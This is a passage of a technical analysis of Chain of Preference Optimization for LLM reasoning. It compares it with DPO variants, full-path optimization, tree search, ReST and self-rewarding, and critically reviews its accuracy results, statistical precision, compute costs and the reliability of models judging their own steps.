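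Contrastive Preference Optimization and Chain of Preference Optimization are both abbreviated "CPO", but only the contrastive method also includes a likelihood term in its loss. Developers should check which method "CPO" refers to in a training library.

Removing pairs of very similar responses may work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a likelihood term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than the likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

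Keeping 15% of CPO's 6,531 pairs would leave a developer with about 980. It is unclear whether that would help with reasoning, since the near-misses a filter removes may be the comparisons that teach the model most. A cautious approach is to delete duplicates and close paraphrases, train with plain DPO, and add the likelihood term if the preferred thoughts become less probable. The choice among the more elaborate losses may matter less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed the original after correction for the number of tests.

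### Whole paths against single steps

Developers can also apply DPO to complete reasoning paths, treating the selected path as preferred and another path from the tree as dispreferred. Zhang and colleagues call this full-path preference optimization (FPO) and argue that it wastes part of the training signal.

Suppose that two paths share their opening tokens, p, and then continue with a and b respectively. The log-probability of each path splits into two parts:

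log π(p, a | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(a | x, p)

log π(p, b | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(b | x, p)

The DPO gradient depends on the difference between these lines. Since log π(p | x) appears in both, it cancels, which leaves

∇log π(a | x, p) − ∇log π(b | x, p)

The pair therefore provides no gradient for the shared opening, or longest common prefix. In Zhang and colleagues' example, one path reads "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 = 11" and the other is identical except that it ends in 15. Only the last number receives any gradient, so the pair doesn't train the model on the first sum. CPO would also compare the first sum with its own siblings.

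They found that the shared opening made up 28% of path length on Bamboogle. With LLaMA-2-7B, FPO's accuracy was 4.6% lower than CPO's in relative terms, and they report that it was also lower than path imitation's. The comparison with path imitation is hard to reconcile with the accuracies they give elsewhere, 32.0% for CPO and 30.4% for path imitation. A 4.6% relative drop from 32.0% is about 30.5%, level with path imitation. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so FPO and CPO differ by about two questions.

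The algebra is correct, but cancellation alone does not make a whole-path pair worse than a CPO pair. If two paths differ only in their last thought, the reference model's terms for the shared opening cancel too, and the remaining loss equals CPO's loss for that last step. CPO doesn't give the earlier thoughts in such a pair any gradient either, because it treats them as context. Its advantage comes from building additional pairs for those thoughts.

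In the small tree about Maine, only one branch besides the selected path reached an answer. It shared the selected path's first two thoughts and ended in "So the final answer is: Maine". If FPO uses only completed paths, it gets one pair from this tree, while CPO gets that pair and five more. The shared pair, which is CPO's last, has the same loss in both methods.

Shared words also cancel within CPO's own pairs. Written out in full, two sibling thoughts might be:

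- Step 2, what is Maine's nickname? Maine is known as the Pine Tree State.
- Step 2, what is Maine's nickname? Maine is known as Vacationland.

The first 10 of the 14 words in the preferred thought are the same in its sibling, so about 70% of the thought receives no gradient from this pair, compared with 28% for whole paths. A sibling that differs earlier, such as a question about Maine's capital, provides gradient for more of the words. FPO can also get gradient for more words when several losing paths leave the selected path at different points.

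FPO still receives gradient over most of the path, since on average 72% of it comes after the shared opening. Even identical words receive gradient there, because they follow different text and so have different probabilities. Fodeh and colleagues see this as a problem. They worked with structured records that differ in only a few important tokens, and argue that DPO spreads too much of its gradient over formatting that both records contain.

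Whole-path pairs also penalise every thought on the losing path after the split, including sound ones. One branch of the small tree lists the Atlantic states, identifies Maine as the easternmost, then gives its nickname, the Pine Tree State. If FPO used this branch as a losing path, it would make three true and useful thoughts less likely. CPO would penalise only the first, because the other two have no selected sibling.

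In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) raise a similar objection, that two wrong paths can contain different numbers of correct steps. Their method ranks many paths by quality and gives each step its own weight in the comparison. Removing the step weights lowered scores by an average of only 0.43 points with one model and 0.25 with another, while removing the ranking lowered them by 2.44 and 1.20. But the weights multiply a difference that is already zero for shared steps, so this test can't show whether the missing gradient on those steps matters. *2D-DPO* (2024) scores segments of each response separately, which reduces the penalty on the better parts of a rejected response.

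Likelihood displacement could also explain FPO's result. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO on whole solutions reached 61.8%, below the 65.2% from only imitating the correct solutions. They sampled each solution separately, starting from the question, so the lower accuracy is unlikely to come from long shared openings. The preferred solutions did become less probable during training, and accuracy recovered when an added likelihood term prevented this.

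The FPO experiment suggests that adding rejected text alone is not enough to beat path imitation, since FPO uses rejected paths and gained little or nothing from them. FPO differs from CPO in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the gap between them. FPO provides no gradient for shared openings, penalises sound thoughts on losing paths, may yield a different number of pairs, and may cause more displacement. The gap could also be due to chance.

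A few further runs would help to separate them:

- **Shared openings:** train FPO only on paths that differ from the first thought onward. If it still trails CPO, cancellation of whole shared thoughts is not the main cause.
- **Number of pairs:** give both methods equally many pairs from the same questions.
- **Displacement:** record the preferred paths' log-probabilities during training. If they don't fall, displacement isn't the cause.

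Adding a likelihood term to FPO would be less informative, because the term both counteracts displacement and restores gradient to the shared opening.

Other comparisons of whole-answer and step-level training have given mixed results. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) compared the two methods using the same data budget and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic. *MDPO* (2025) compared them on two mathematics benchmarks.

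| Source | Model | Test | DPO on whole answers | DPO on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Average of four | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | Average of four | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Average of four | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| *MDPO* | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | MATH | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| *MDPO* | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM-HARD | 42.6% | 42.9% |

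The larger gains occurred on reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. A single label for such a long answer gives little information about which step went wrong, so step-level labels can help more. But Xiong and colleagues also obtained the two kinds of labels differently. They labelled whole answers by whether the final result was correct, and steps by generating eight continuations to estimate how often each step led to a correct result. The step-level method therefore had more information about every choice, which may explain some of its advantage. CPO's paths have only three or four short thoughts and its labels come from the model's own search, so these gains are not a reliable guide to what CPO can achieve.

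### Training settings

Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for all three models:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | How strongly changes relative to the reference model count |
| LoRA rank | 8 | How many weights training can change |
| LoRA α | 16 | How strongly the added weights affect the model |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | The size of each update |
| Batch size | 32 | How many pairs contribute to one update |
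| Epochs | Up to 4 | How many times training goes through the data |
| Early stopping | On a validation set | When training ends |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices and r is the rank. A typical matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of that number. With α = 16, the scale α/r is 2. This α is unrelated to the weight of the likelihood term.

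LoRA also saves memory. DPO needs probabilities from the reference model, which normally means keeping a second copy of the model in memory. With LoRA, the training program can switch off the added weights and use the original model as the reference. It can also compute the reference probabilities once and store them, because they never change.

A low β lets the model move further from the reference. The loss on a pair falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches about 2.25. To reach that margin, the preferred thought must gain 22.5 in log-probability on its sibling at β = 0.1, but only 4.5 at β = 0.5. Pairs therefore continue to change the weights for longer at β = 0.1, which leaves more room for both useful learning and displacement.

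The learning rate and number of epochs limit how far this goes. With 6,531 pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch takes about 204 updates and four take about 816. The data contains only about 726 different preferred thoughts, so each appears around 36 times in a full run, and overfitting is a real risk. Shuffling the pairs keeps the nine that share a preferred thought from dominating one batch. For path imitation, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate twice as high, 1 × 10⁻⁵.

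Early stopping is meant to end training before overfitting reduces performance on held-out questions. Zhang and colleagues base it on performance on a random validation set. If this means accuracy, early stopping requires reference answers, although the search and labelling do not. A developer without reference answers could use the DPO loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop, but that loss can keep falling while the preferred thoughts lose probability. The program should therefore record the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected thoughts separately, on both training and held-out pairs, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data too.

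## Results on question answering, fact verification and arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CPO on three models from 2023: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over seven datasets, a single chain from a CPO-trained model scored about as well as tree search on the same model without CPO training. Compared with tree search, the CPO-trained model did best on arithmetic and worst on questions that combine several facts.

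### The datasets and the test

Three of the datasets contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one place. Bamboogle has 125 handwritten questions. According to *OptiSet* (2026), the dataset's creators kept questions that search engines often fail to answer even though the evidence is on Wikipedia. *MARCH* (2026) describes HotpotQA as requiring reasoning over several Wikipedia passages, and 2WikiMultiHopQA as requiring two articles.

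The question about when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army is of this kind. Before CPO training, the model's chain included the correct date, May 27, 1827, but then moved on to Poe's death and ended with the date of death as the answer. After training, the chain ended with the enlistment date, though it still began with an unnecessary step about when Poe died. In both cases the model had no passage to read and recalled the facts from memory.

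The fact-verification datasets are FEVER, FEVEROUS and VitaminC. Each item contains a claim to check against evidence from Wikipedia, and the verdict is that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. FEVEROUS includes evidence from tables. VitaminC pairs a claim with passages that differ slightly but call for different verdicts. In an invented example, the claim is "Fewer than 500 people attended the concert." A passage that puts attendance at 480 supports it, and an edited version that gives 520 refutes it.

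SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems made by altering existing ones. Some contain a number that the solver should ignore, as in this invented example: "A shop has 14 red pens and 8 blue pens. It sells 5 red pens. How many red pens are left?"

Zhang and colleagues took the four worked examples in each prompt from earlier research. They tested at most 300 randomly chosen items per dataset and trained on each dataset separately, so each base model's CPO scores come from seven fine-tuned models. They report averages over three runs with different random seeds.

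Tree search had improved accuracy on these tasks, which was another reason for choosing them. This is sensible for a distillation experiment, since otherwise there would be little to distil, but the results don't cover tasks where search doesn't help.

### Average accuracy

| Model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Path imitation | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.0% | 39.1% | 38.3% | 40.9% |
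| LLaMA-2-13B | 41.4% | 45.8% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 47.8% | 45.8% | 49.1% |

The first two columns of scores are for untrained models. CPO scored higher than chain-of-thought reasoning by the untrained model in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Its average score was higher than that of tree-of-thought search with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and slightly lower with LLaMA-2-13B.

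On these seven datasets, tree-of-thought search scored only about 3 to 4 points higher than chain-of-thought reasoning before training, compared with a 70-point gain for GPT-4 on Game of 24. Matching search on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that trained chain-of-thought reasoning could match it on a puzzle like Game of 24.

Path imitation gained 1.6 points on average. CPO scored higher than path imitation in 19 of the 21 combinations, tied in one and scored lower in one. Its largest lead was 10.3 points, on SVAMP with Mistral-7B. CPO raised accuracy there from 65.3% to 69.3%, while path imitation lowered it to 59.0%, so more than half of the lead comes from the drop under path imitation.

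### Differences between tasks

The next table gives CPO's accuracy on each dataset, with the accuracy of tree search in brackets.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 32.0 (33.6) | 52.0 (53.8) | 45.6 (46.4) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.7 (28.6) | 30.3 (36.3) | 31.7 (28.4) |
| HotpotQA | 24.0 (23.0) | 30.3 (32.0) | 29.4 (30.0) |
| FEVER | 53.2 (47.3) | 49.2 (48.8) | 59.9 (61.4) |
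| FEVEROUS | 49.0 (47.5) | 50.7 (51.3) | 54.0 (50.5) |
| VitaminC | 52.7 (50.7) | 54.0 (52.5) | 53.7 (52.2) |
| SVAMP | 46.0 (42.7) | 50.0 (45.7) | 69.3 (66.0) |

Grouping these by task and averaging over the three models gives a clearer pattern:

| Task | Chain of thought | Tree search | CPO | CPO beat search in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 30.9% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 3 of 9 |
| Fact verification | 48.4% | 51.4% | 52.9% | 7 of 9 |
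| Arithmetic | 47.8% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 3 of 3 |

There are two possible reasons why a chain could beat the search that produced its training data. First, the search samples its thoughts with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.9 on SVAMP, while the untrained chain always takes the most probable next token and the trained chain probably does the same. Random sampling can introduce arithmetic errors, and the evaluator may not catch them all. Second, a mistaken verdict can ruin the search on one question, whereas training combines the results of about 200 searches, so some of their mistakes may cancel out. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

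In fact verification, there are so few possible verdicts that a model can gain accuracy just by changing how often it gives each one. Most of the scores are around 50%, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how common each verdict was in their samples, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain reflects better reasoning. Separate accuracies for supported, refuted and undecided claims would help.

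On multi-hop questions, tree-of-thought search scored 0.8 points higher than CPO on average. Excluding the comparison with LLaMA-2-13B on 2WikiMultiHopQA reduces the average lead to 0.1 points.

The results also depend on the metric. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores for these questions, which give partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. On F1, search averaged 32.2 and CPO 32.0, and the gap for LLaMA-2-13B on 2WikiMultiHopQA shrank from 6.0 points to 2.4. For LLaMA-2-7B, the higher-scoring method changed on two of the three datasets.

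The accuracy measure is evidently more lenient than an exact match with the reference answer. Search with LLaMA-2-13B had an accuracy of 53.8% on Bamboogle but an F1 score of only 43.0, and exact-match accuracy can never exceed F1 because an exact match earns full F1 credit. The measure may accept any answer that contains the reference. These percentages are therefore not comparable with exact-match scores from other work.

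### How precise the scores are

If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This is close to 3 points for 300 questions and slightly over 4 for Bamboogle's 125. With LLaMA-2-7B, search answered 42 Bamboogle questions correctly (33.6%) and CPO answered 40 (32.0%). A difference of two questions is far too small to show which method is better.

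When two methods answer the same n questions and the gap between their scores is small, its standard error is about √(d / n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. Zhang and colleagues do not report d. If d were 20%, the standard error would be 2.6 points for 300 questions and 4.0 points for Bamboogle. Only two of the 21 gaps between CPO and search would then exceed two standard errors: CPO's 5.9-point lead on FEVER with LLaMA-2-7B, and its 6.0-point deficit on 2WikiMultiHopQA with LLaMA-2-13B. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one such gap.

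Averaging over seven datasets reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points per model under the same assumption. CPO's average differed from search's by +1.8, −0.6 and +1.3 points, all within two standard errors. For LLaMA-2-13B, the plausible range runs from a 2.7-point lead for search to a 1.5-point lead for CPO. CPO may therefore have recovered less than half of search's 4.4-point advantage over the untrained chain, or it may have slightly outperformed search. "Comparable" seems fair, but the evidence that CPO is better than search is weak. The evidence that CPO improves on an untrained chain is much stronger, because those gains are more than three times the standard error for every model.

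Repeating the experiment with three seeds reduces the effect of randomness in sampling and training, but it doesn't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of test questions unless each run also draws new ones. Some of the Bamboogle scores may also come from single runs. Of the nine scores for search, path imitation and CPO, seven correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 125, and an average of three differing runs would do so only about a third of the time.

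Zhang and colleagues mark 16 of CPO's 21 scores as significantly better than path imitation's (p < 0.01). These marks are not evidence that CPO equals or beats search. The paper doesn't name the test, but it can't be one that treats the questions as a random sample. On Bamboogle with LLaMA-2-7B, for example, a gain from 30.4% to 32.0%, or from 38 correct answers to 40, is marked as significant. Even if CPO got the same 38 questions right plus two more, a standard exact test for paired answers would give p = 0.5. The test may instead compare the three seeds, in which case it shows that the gain is repeatable on those questions, but not that it would hold on new ones.

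### Why search might keep a lead on multi-hop questions

The lead may not be real, because much of it comes from one comparison. If it is real, a likely reason is that answering multi-hop questions depends heavily on what the model can recall. This explanation is conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues do not analyse which questions each method got wrong.

A model may recall an obscure fact on only some attempts. Search samples 10 candidates for each thought, so it has more chances than a single chain to produce the right fact, which the evaluator may then identify as correct. Training on 200 other questions can teach a model to find the easternmost state before its nickname, but it is unlikely to teach the model a nickname that it rarely recalls.

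Arithmetic and fact verification may depend more on habits that carry over from one question to another. A model that has learned to ignore irrelevant numbers can do so in a new problem, and a model that has learned to compare claims carefully with their evidence can check a claim it hasn't seen before.

This explanation also has a weakness, because search averaged higher than CPO on multi-hop questions only with LLaMA-2-13B (40.7% against 37.5%). CPO's average was slightly higher with LLaMA-2-7B (28.6% against 28.4%) and Mistral-7B (35.6% against 34.9%). If search did better mainly because it gave the model more chances to recall facts, it should have helped all three models. Perhaps the larger model had stored more facts that it could recall only sometimes, or was better at identifying them, but the difference could also be chance.

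A developer could test the idea by collecting the questions that tree search answers correctly and the trained chain doesn't, then checking where each chain goes wrong. If most chains contain the right smaller questions but an incorrectly recalled fact, more preference training of the same kind probably won't help much, but access to a search engine or a set of documents might. If most chains contain the wrong smaller questions, better preference pairs could still close the gap.

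### ReST and self-rewarding

Zhang and colleagues also compared CPO with two other ways of training a model on its own output. In reinforced self-training (ReST), the model generates many answers, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best answers. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own answers, and the developer uses the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. Both methods can run for several rounds.

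| Model | ReST | Self-rewarding | Path imitation | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 37.2% | 37.5% | 38.3% | 40.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 42.0% | 42.8% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 49.1% |

CPO scored higher than ReST and self-rewarding on every dataset with every model, but both of those methods had been modified. ReST normally relies on an external reward model, and self-rewarding normally starts with some human-labelled data. To compare the methods on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model and the labelled data with the language model's own judgements, using the same kind of prompt as in CPO.

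That is a reasonable test of which method makes the best use of a model's own scores, but weak evidence of how well ReST works with a good reward model. The adapted ReST improved accuracy over untrained chain-of-thought by only about 0.7 points on average, and reduced it on several datasets. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers or rounds each method used, so CPO may also have used more computation.

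Neither method did clearly better than path imitation, which suggests that CPO's advantage comes from something more specific than training on self-judged text, possibly from comparing single steps. Later work on self-rewarding methods also compares steps. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies DPO to the best and worst candidates for each reasoning step, then repeats the process with the newly trained model.

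### Seconds per question

| Model | Chain of thought | Tree search | CPO | Search time ÷ CPO time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 37.4 s | 1,749.1 s | 37.9 s | 46 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 54.8 s | 2,186.9 s | 56.2 s | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 s | 4,229.4 s | 47.9 s | 88 |

A model trained with CPO takes about as long to answer as one using ordinary chain-of-thought, because both generate the same kind of text. The reported 57.5-fold speed-up is the total search time for all three models divided by their total CPO time, so it isn't the speed-up for any single model. Searches were slowest with Mistral-7B on FEVEROUS, taking 92 minutes on average.

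These times depend on more than model size. Mistral-7B is close in size to LLaMA-2-7B, and its chains took only about a quarter longer, but its searches took 2.4 times as long. It may have generated longer thoughts and justifications, or deeper trees.

Speed also depends on the serving software. Zhang and colleagues used Hugging Face's Accelerate library on a single A100 processor. Their sample chain about Maine's nickname has around 45 words, so if chains of similar length took an average of 38 seconds, the model generated little more than one word per second. Software designed for fast serving can generate dozens of words per second with a model of this size on the same processor. The model may often have continued writing after its final answer until it reached a length limit, which would make a single chain look slower than it needs to be.

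Faster software would speed up the two methods by different amounts. Sibling thoughts begin from the same text, so a program can process that text once, reuse the result and generate the siblings together. *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates* (2025) describes Dynamic Parallel Tree Search, a method that expands branches in parallel and concentrates computation on the promising ones. A well-engineered search might therefore be much less than 46 times slower than a chain. But the ratio could rise if stopping promptly at the final answer shortens the chain's time.

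Running 50 branches in parallel shortens one user's wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation, and it occupies capacity that could serve other users. Developers therefore need to compare total tokens and processor time per question under a realistic load, as well as the delay.

### When the training search pays for itself

Searching 200 training questions with LLaMA-2-7B takes 349,820 seconds, or about 97 GPU-hours.

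After training, each answered question takes 37.9 seconds instead of 1,749.1, a saving of 1,711.2 seconds. The initial search has paid for itself after

349,820 / 1,711.2 ≈ 204 questions.

The break-even point is close to 200 questions because answering a question by search takes as long as searching a training question, while answering with a chain takes very little time. If search takes r times as long as a chain and the developer searches n training questions, the break-even point is n × r / (r − 1). At n = 200, this is 202 questions for Mistral-7B and 205 for LLaMA-2-13B. If better software reduced r to 10, it would still be only 222. Hardware speed hardly matters, provided that the training search and the search it replaces run on the same system.

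This calculation leaves out training time. Each GPU-hour of training raises LLaMA-2-7B's break-even point by about two questions, so a run of several hours makes little difference. Failed runs and repeated searches with different settings could easily add more. The calculation also covers only one task. Training separately on all seven datasets, at 200 questions each, would require about 680 GPU-hours of search with LLaMA-2-7B.

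This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise use search on every question. Many would use an ordinary chain instead, and for them CPO never saves any time. They would use 97 GPU-hours to gain an average of 4.9 points with LLaMA-2-7B. Another alternative is self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains. It needs no training and would still take far less time than search, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison.

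### Newer models

*DiffCoT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran tree search, path imitation and CPO on four newer models, using three mathematics datasets. One dataset was SVAMP, where CPO had shown its clearest advantage in 2024.

| Model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Path imitation | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.8% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
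| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Ministral3-8B | 82.6% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 82.5% |

CPO's average gain over an untrained chain on SVAMP was about 0.4 points, compared with 7.3 for the three older models. Its lead over path imitation had also almost disappeared. CPO matched search, beating it in 14 of 28 comparisons across all three datasets (with the MATH dataset split into five difficulty levels). But search was hardly better than an ordinary chain, so matching it was little improvement.

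Newer models have less room to improve on SVAMP, but this can't be the whole explanation. On the hardest level of MATH, where every untrained chain scored below 5%, neither search nor CPO changed accuracy by more than a percentage point. Cao and colleagues suggest that both methods do worse when a model judges its own steps poorly, because the search may favour plausible but wrong paths. They may also have tuned CPO less carefully than its creators did, because they were presenting a competing method.

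No one appears to have published a re-run of CPO on question answering or fact verification with newer models, though one could exist in the appendix of a paper on another method. Researchers still use the multi-hop datasets. For example, *SIPO* (2026) tests Qwen3 models, trained with reinforcement learning on tree-structured attempts, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. But its models can look up Wikipedia passages, its scores count only exact matches, and it doesn't compare against CPO. These results therefore don't show whether a CPO-trained chain would still match search on multi-hop questions when the model must rely on memory.

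## Which choices matter, and what happens when the model mislabels its own steps

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of rejected thoughts in CPO's training data, the number of questions used to produce it and the mixture of tasks. They ran these ablations (tests that change one part of a method at a time) mainly on Bamboogle with LLaMA-2-7B. Chain-of-thought reasoning answered 37 of the 125 questions correctly without CPO training and 40 with it, so most of the effects amount to a few questions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the model's own judgements produce wrong preference pairs, which may matter more than any of these choices.

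### Rejected thoughts, number of questions and mixture of tasks

To test the value of rejected thoughts, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training data that included them. At 0%, the model trained only on preferred thoughts, with the path-imitation loss. At 50%, half of the data included rejected sibling thoughts and used the DPO loss, while the other half used path imitation. The 100% setting is CPO. Accuracy rose consistently as this share increased, and they report broadly similar trends for other models and datasets.

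The two ends of that range are only two correct answers apart, so the shape of the curve between them means little. The main results are better evidence that rejected thoughts help, because CPO beat path imitation in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. However, each preferred thought appears in nine pairs under CPO but only once per epoch under path imitation, so some of the gain may come from this repetition. Repeating each preferred thought nine times in path imitation would separate the two effects.

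The second ablation varied the number of searched questions from 0 to 200. The trained model did worse than the untrained one with fewer than 80 questions and better with 120, and more questions made little further difference. At about 33 pairs per question, these thresholds correspond to roughly 2,600 and 3,900 pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the initial drop, which is plausible because 80 questions supply only about 290 different preferred thoughts. A developer who tries the method on 50 questions might therefore abandon it too early. But the thresholds come from a curve that ends only three correct answers above its starting point, and they could easily differ for another model or task.

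The source of the training questions is also unclear. The test used all 125 Bamboogle questions, but this ablation trains on up to 200, so some must have come from elsewhere. If any of the others were also in the test set, the model trained on searches of questions it later had to answer, although without their reference answers.

The mixture of tasks had the largest effect:

| Training data | Path imitation | CPO |
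|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle only | 30.4% | 32.0% |
| Three question-answering datasets | 31.2% | 35.2% |
| All seven datasets | 29.6% | 35.2% |

Mixing gave CPO four more correct answers, while path imitation's score changed by at most one. Adding fact verification and arithmetic to the question-answering data neither helped nor hurt CPO. Perhaps preference pairs from different tasks teach the same skill, such as choosing a next step that bears on the question, whereas imitation mostly teaches the wording of each task. The mixed datasets were probably larger as well as more varied. Variety seems the likelier cause of the gain, since accuracy had levelled off at 120 questions of one kind, but showing this would require a comparison at equal size.

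Zhang and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time in their main experiments, to match the other methods, so those results may understate what CPO can do. Mixing the datasets also leaves a developer with one model to maintain instead of seven. Mixing seems a sensible default, though a gain of four questions on one dataset is weak evidence for it.

### Three ways a pair can be wrong

Search with LLaMA-2-7B averaged 39.1% accuracy on the test questions. If the training questions were about as hard, around 60% of the selected paths ended in a wrong answer. The share of wrong pairs could be lower, because a path that fails at its last step can still contain good earlier steps, and a bad thought can be correctly preferred to a worse one.

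The most obvious error occurs when the search selects a wrong path and rejects a sibling that would have led to the right answer. The resulting preference pair then trains the model to favor the wrong path.

The search can also reject a sound alternative, such as one that states the same fact in different words. This may be the most common error, because CPO rejects all nine siblings whatever their quality. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, sampled candidate steps from one shared starting point in a mathematics problem and had the model finish the solution 16 times from each. The median candidate led to a correct answer 94% of the time, and only two of the 27 fell to 50% or below. If CPO's siblings were like these, most of its pairs would contain two steps of nearly equal quality. CPO's siblings may vary more, since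 LLaMA-2 is a much weaker model than those in this study, but the all-siblings rule probably still rejects many sound steps.

Finally, a wrong step can lead to a right answer, so a check of final answers can accept a flawed solution. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) includes two examples from its trained model. In the first, the task is to find f(−5), given f(x) = x⁷ + ax³ + cx and f(5) = 3. The model writes the middle term of f(5) as 5a instead of 125a, but still gives the correct answer, −3. In the second, it concludes that f(c) = c for every c, which is false for the function in question, and still arrives at the right number.

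The "Annabel Lee" example could involve two of these errors at once. The search selected a thought that wrongly dates Poe's enlistment to August, although the untrained model's ordinary chain had given May 27 for the same smaller question. An ordinary chain takes the most probable token at each step, so the ten sampled siblings very likely included the May date. In that case, labelling this tree would produce a preference pair that ranks a false date above a true one, even though the path ends in an acceptable answer.

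Zhang and colleagues print these chains to show that the trained model's reasoning resembles the search's, but the two give different dates. The trained model still gave May 27, so in this example at least, training changed how the model organised its steps but not the facts it recalled.

### How well models judge their own reasoning

The best direct measurement comes from Xie and colleagues, who also trained a model on step-level preferences from a tree search. They gave the model a question and a proposed solution, asked whether the solution was heading in the right direction, and used the probability of the option "correct" as the score. They ran the evaluation with and without the reference answer in the prompt and reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of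 50%.

| Dataset | AUC with reference answer | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.6% | 48.1% |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 65.2% | 55.8% |

Without the reference answer, the scores were somewhat informative on school mathematics and useless on competition problems. They were still far from perfect with it, although the model only had to compare two answers. Xie and colleagues used a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and read the score from a single token. CPO has the model write a justification and averages several verdicts, so these numbers don't measure its evaluator. But that evaluator works without a reference answer, which makes the right-hand column the relevant one.

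Xie and colleagues also report that adding ground truth raised the accuracy of their training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. Even the lower figure may not be a label-free result, because their standard reward includes a term for whether the final answer is correct. The ground truth added in this comparison seems to mean complete reference solutions.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how often a model scored the correct program in a pair above the incorrect one. On GSM8K, the rates were 48.6% for CodeLlama-7B, 62.2% for CodeLlama-13B and 93.8% for GPT-4-Turbo. They then simulated evaluators of known accuracy by randomly inverting correct scores. When the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did worse than sampling several complete programs and picking the highest-scoring one. It did better only once accuracy reached about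 90%.

Chen and colleagues' search evaluated completed programs because the models struggled to judge partial ones in early trials. CPO's evaluator, by contrast, has to judge partial reasoning at every step except the last. Chen and colleagues worked with database queries and mathematics, so the 90% threshold for evaluator accuracy may not apply to question answering, where Zhang and colleagues' search did beat chain-of-thought reasoning. But a 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to judge its own reasoning that accurately, which may be one reason the gains from search were only 3 to 4 points.

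Stronger models are not always better judges of their own answers. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39% of a set of Indian riddles correctly, the best score in the study. When asked to check its answers, it accepted every correct one and more than 95% of the incorrect ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would have raised its accuracy to about 40%. In CPO's search, an evaluator like this would rate nearly every thought "likely", and the choice of path would depend on how the program breaks ties.

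It is hard to predict where self-evaluation will work. *Circe* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's correctness from its confidence and internal computations. Among the existing methods, one was best on mathematics, another on reasoning and a third on factual knowledge. A developer therefore can't assume an evaluator that worked on arithmetic will also work on multi-hop questions.

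Models can learn to judge their steps better. Xiong, Liu and colleagues trained a small adapter that lets a model reject a bad step and sample another. Accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points across three models, which generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as much text. But the adapter's training labels came from checking final answers, a form of supervision CPO is meant to do without.

### Why training can survive wrong labels

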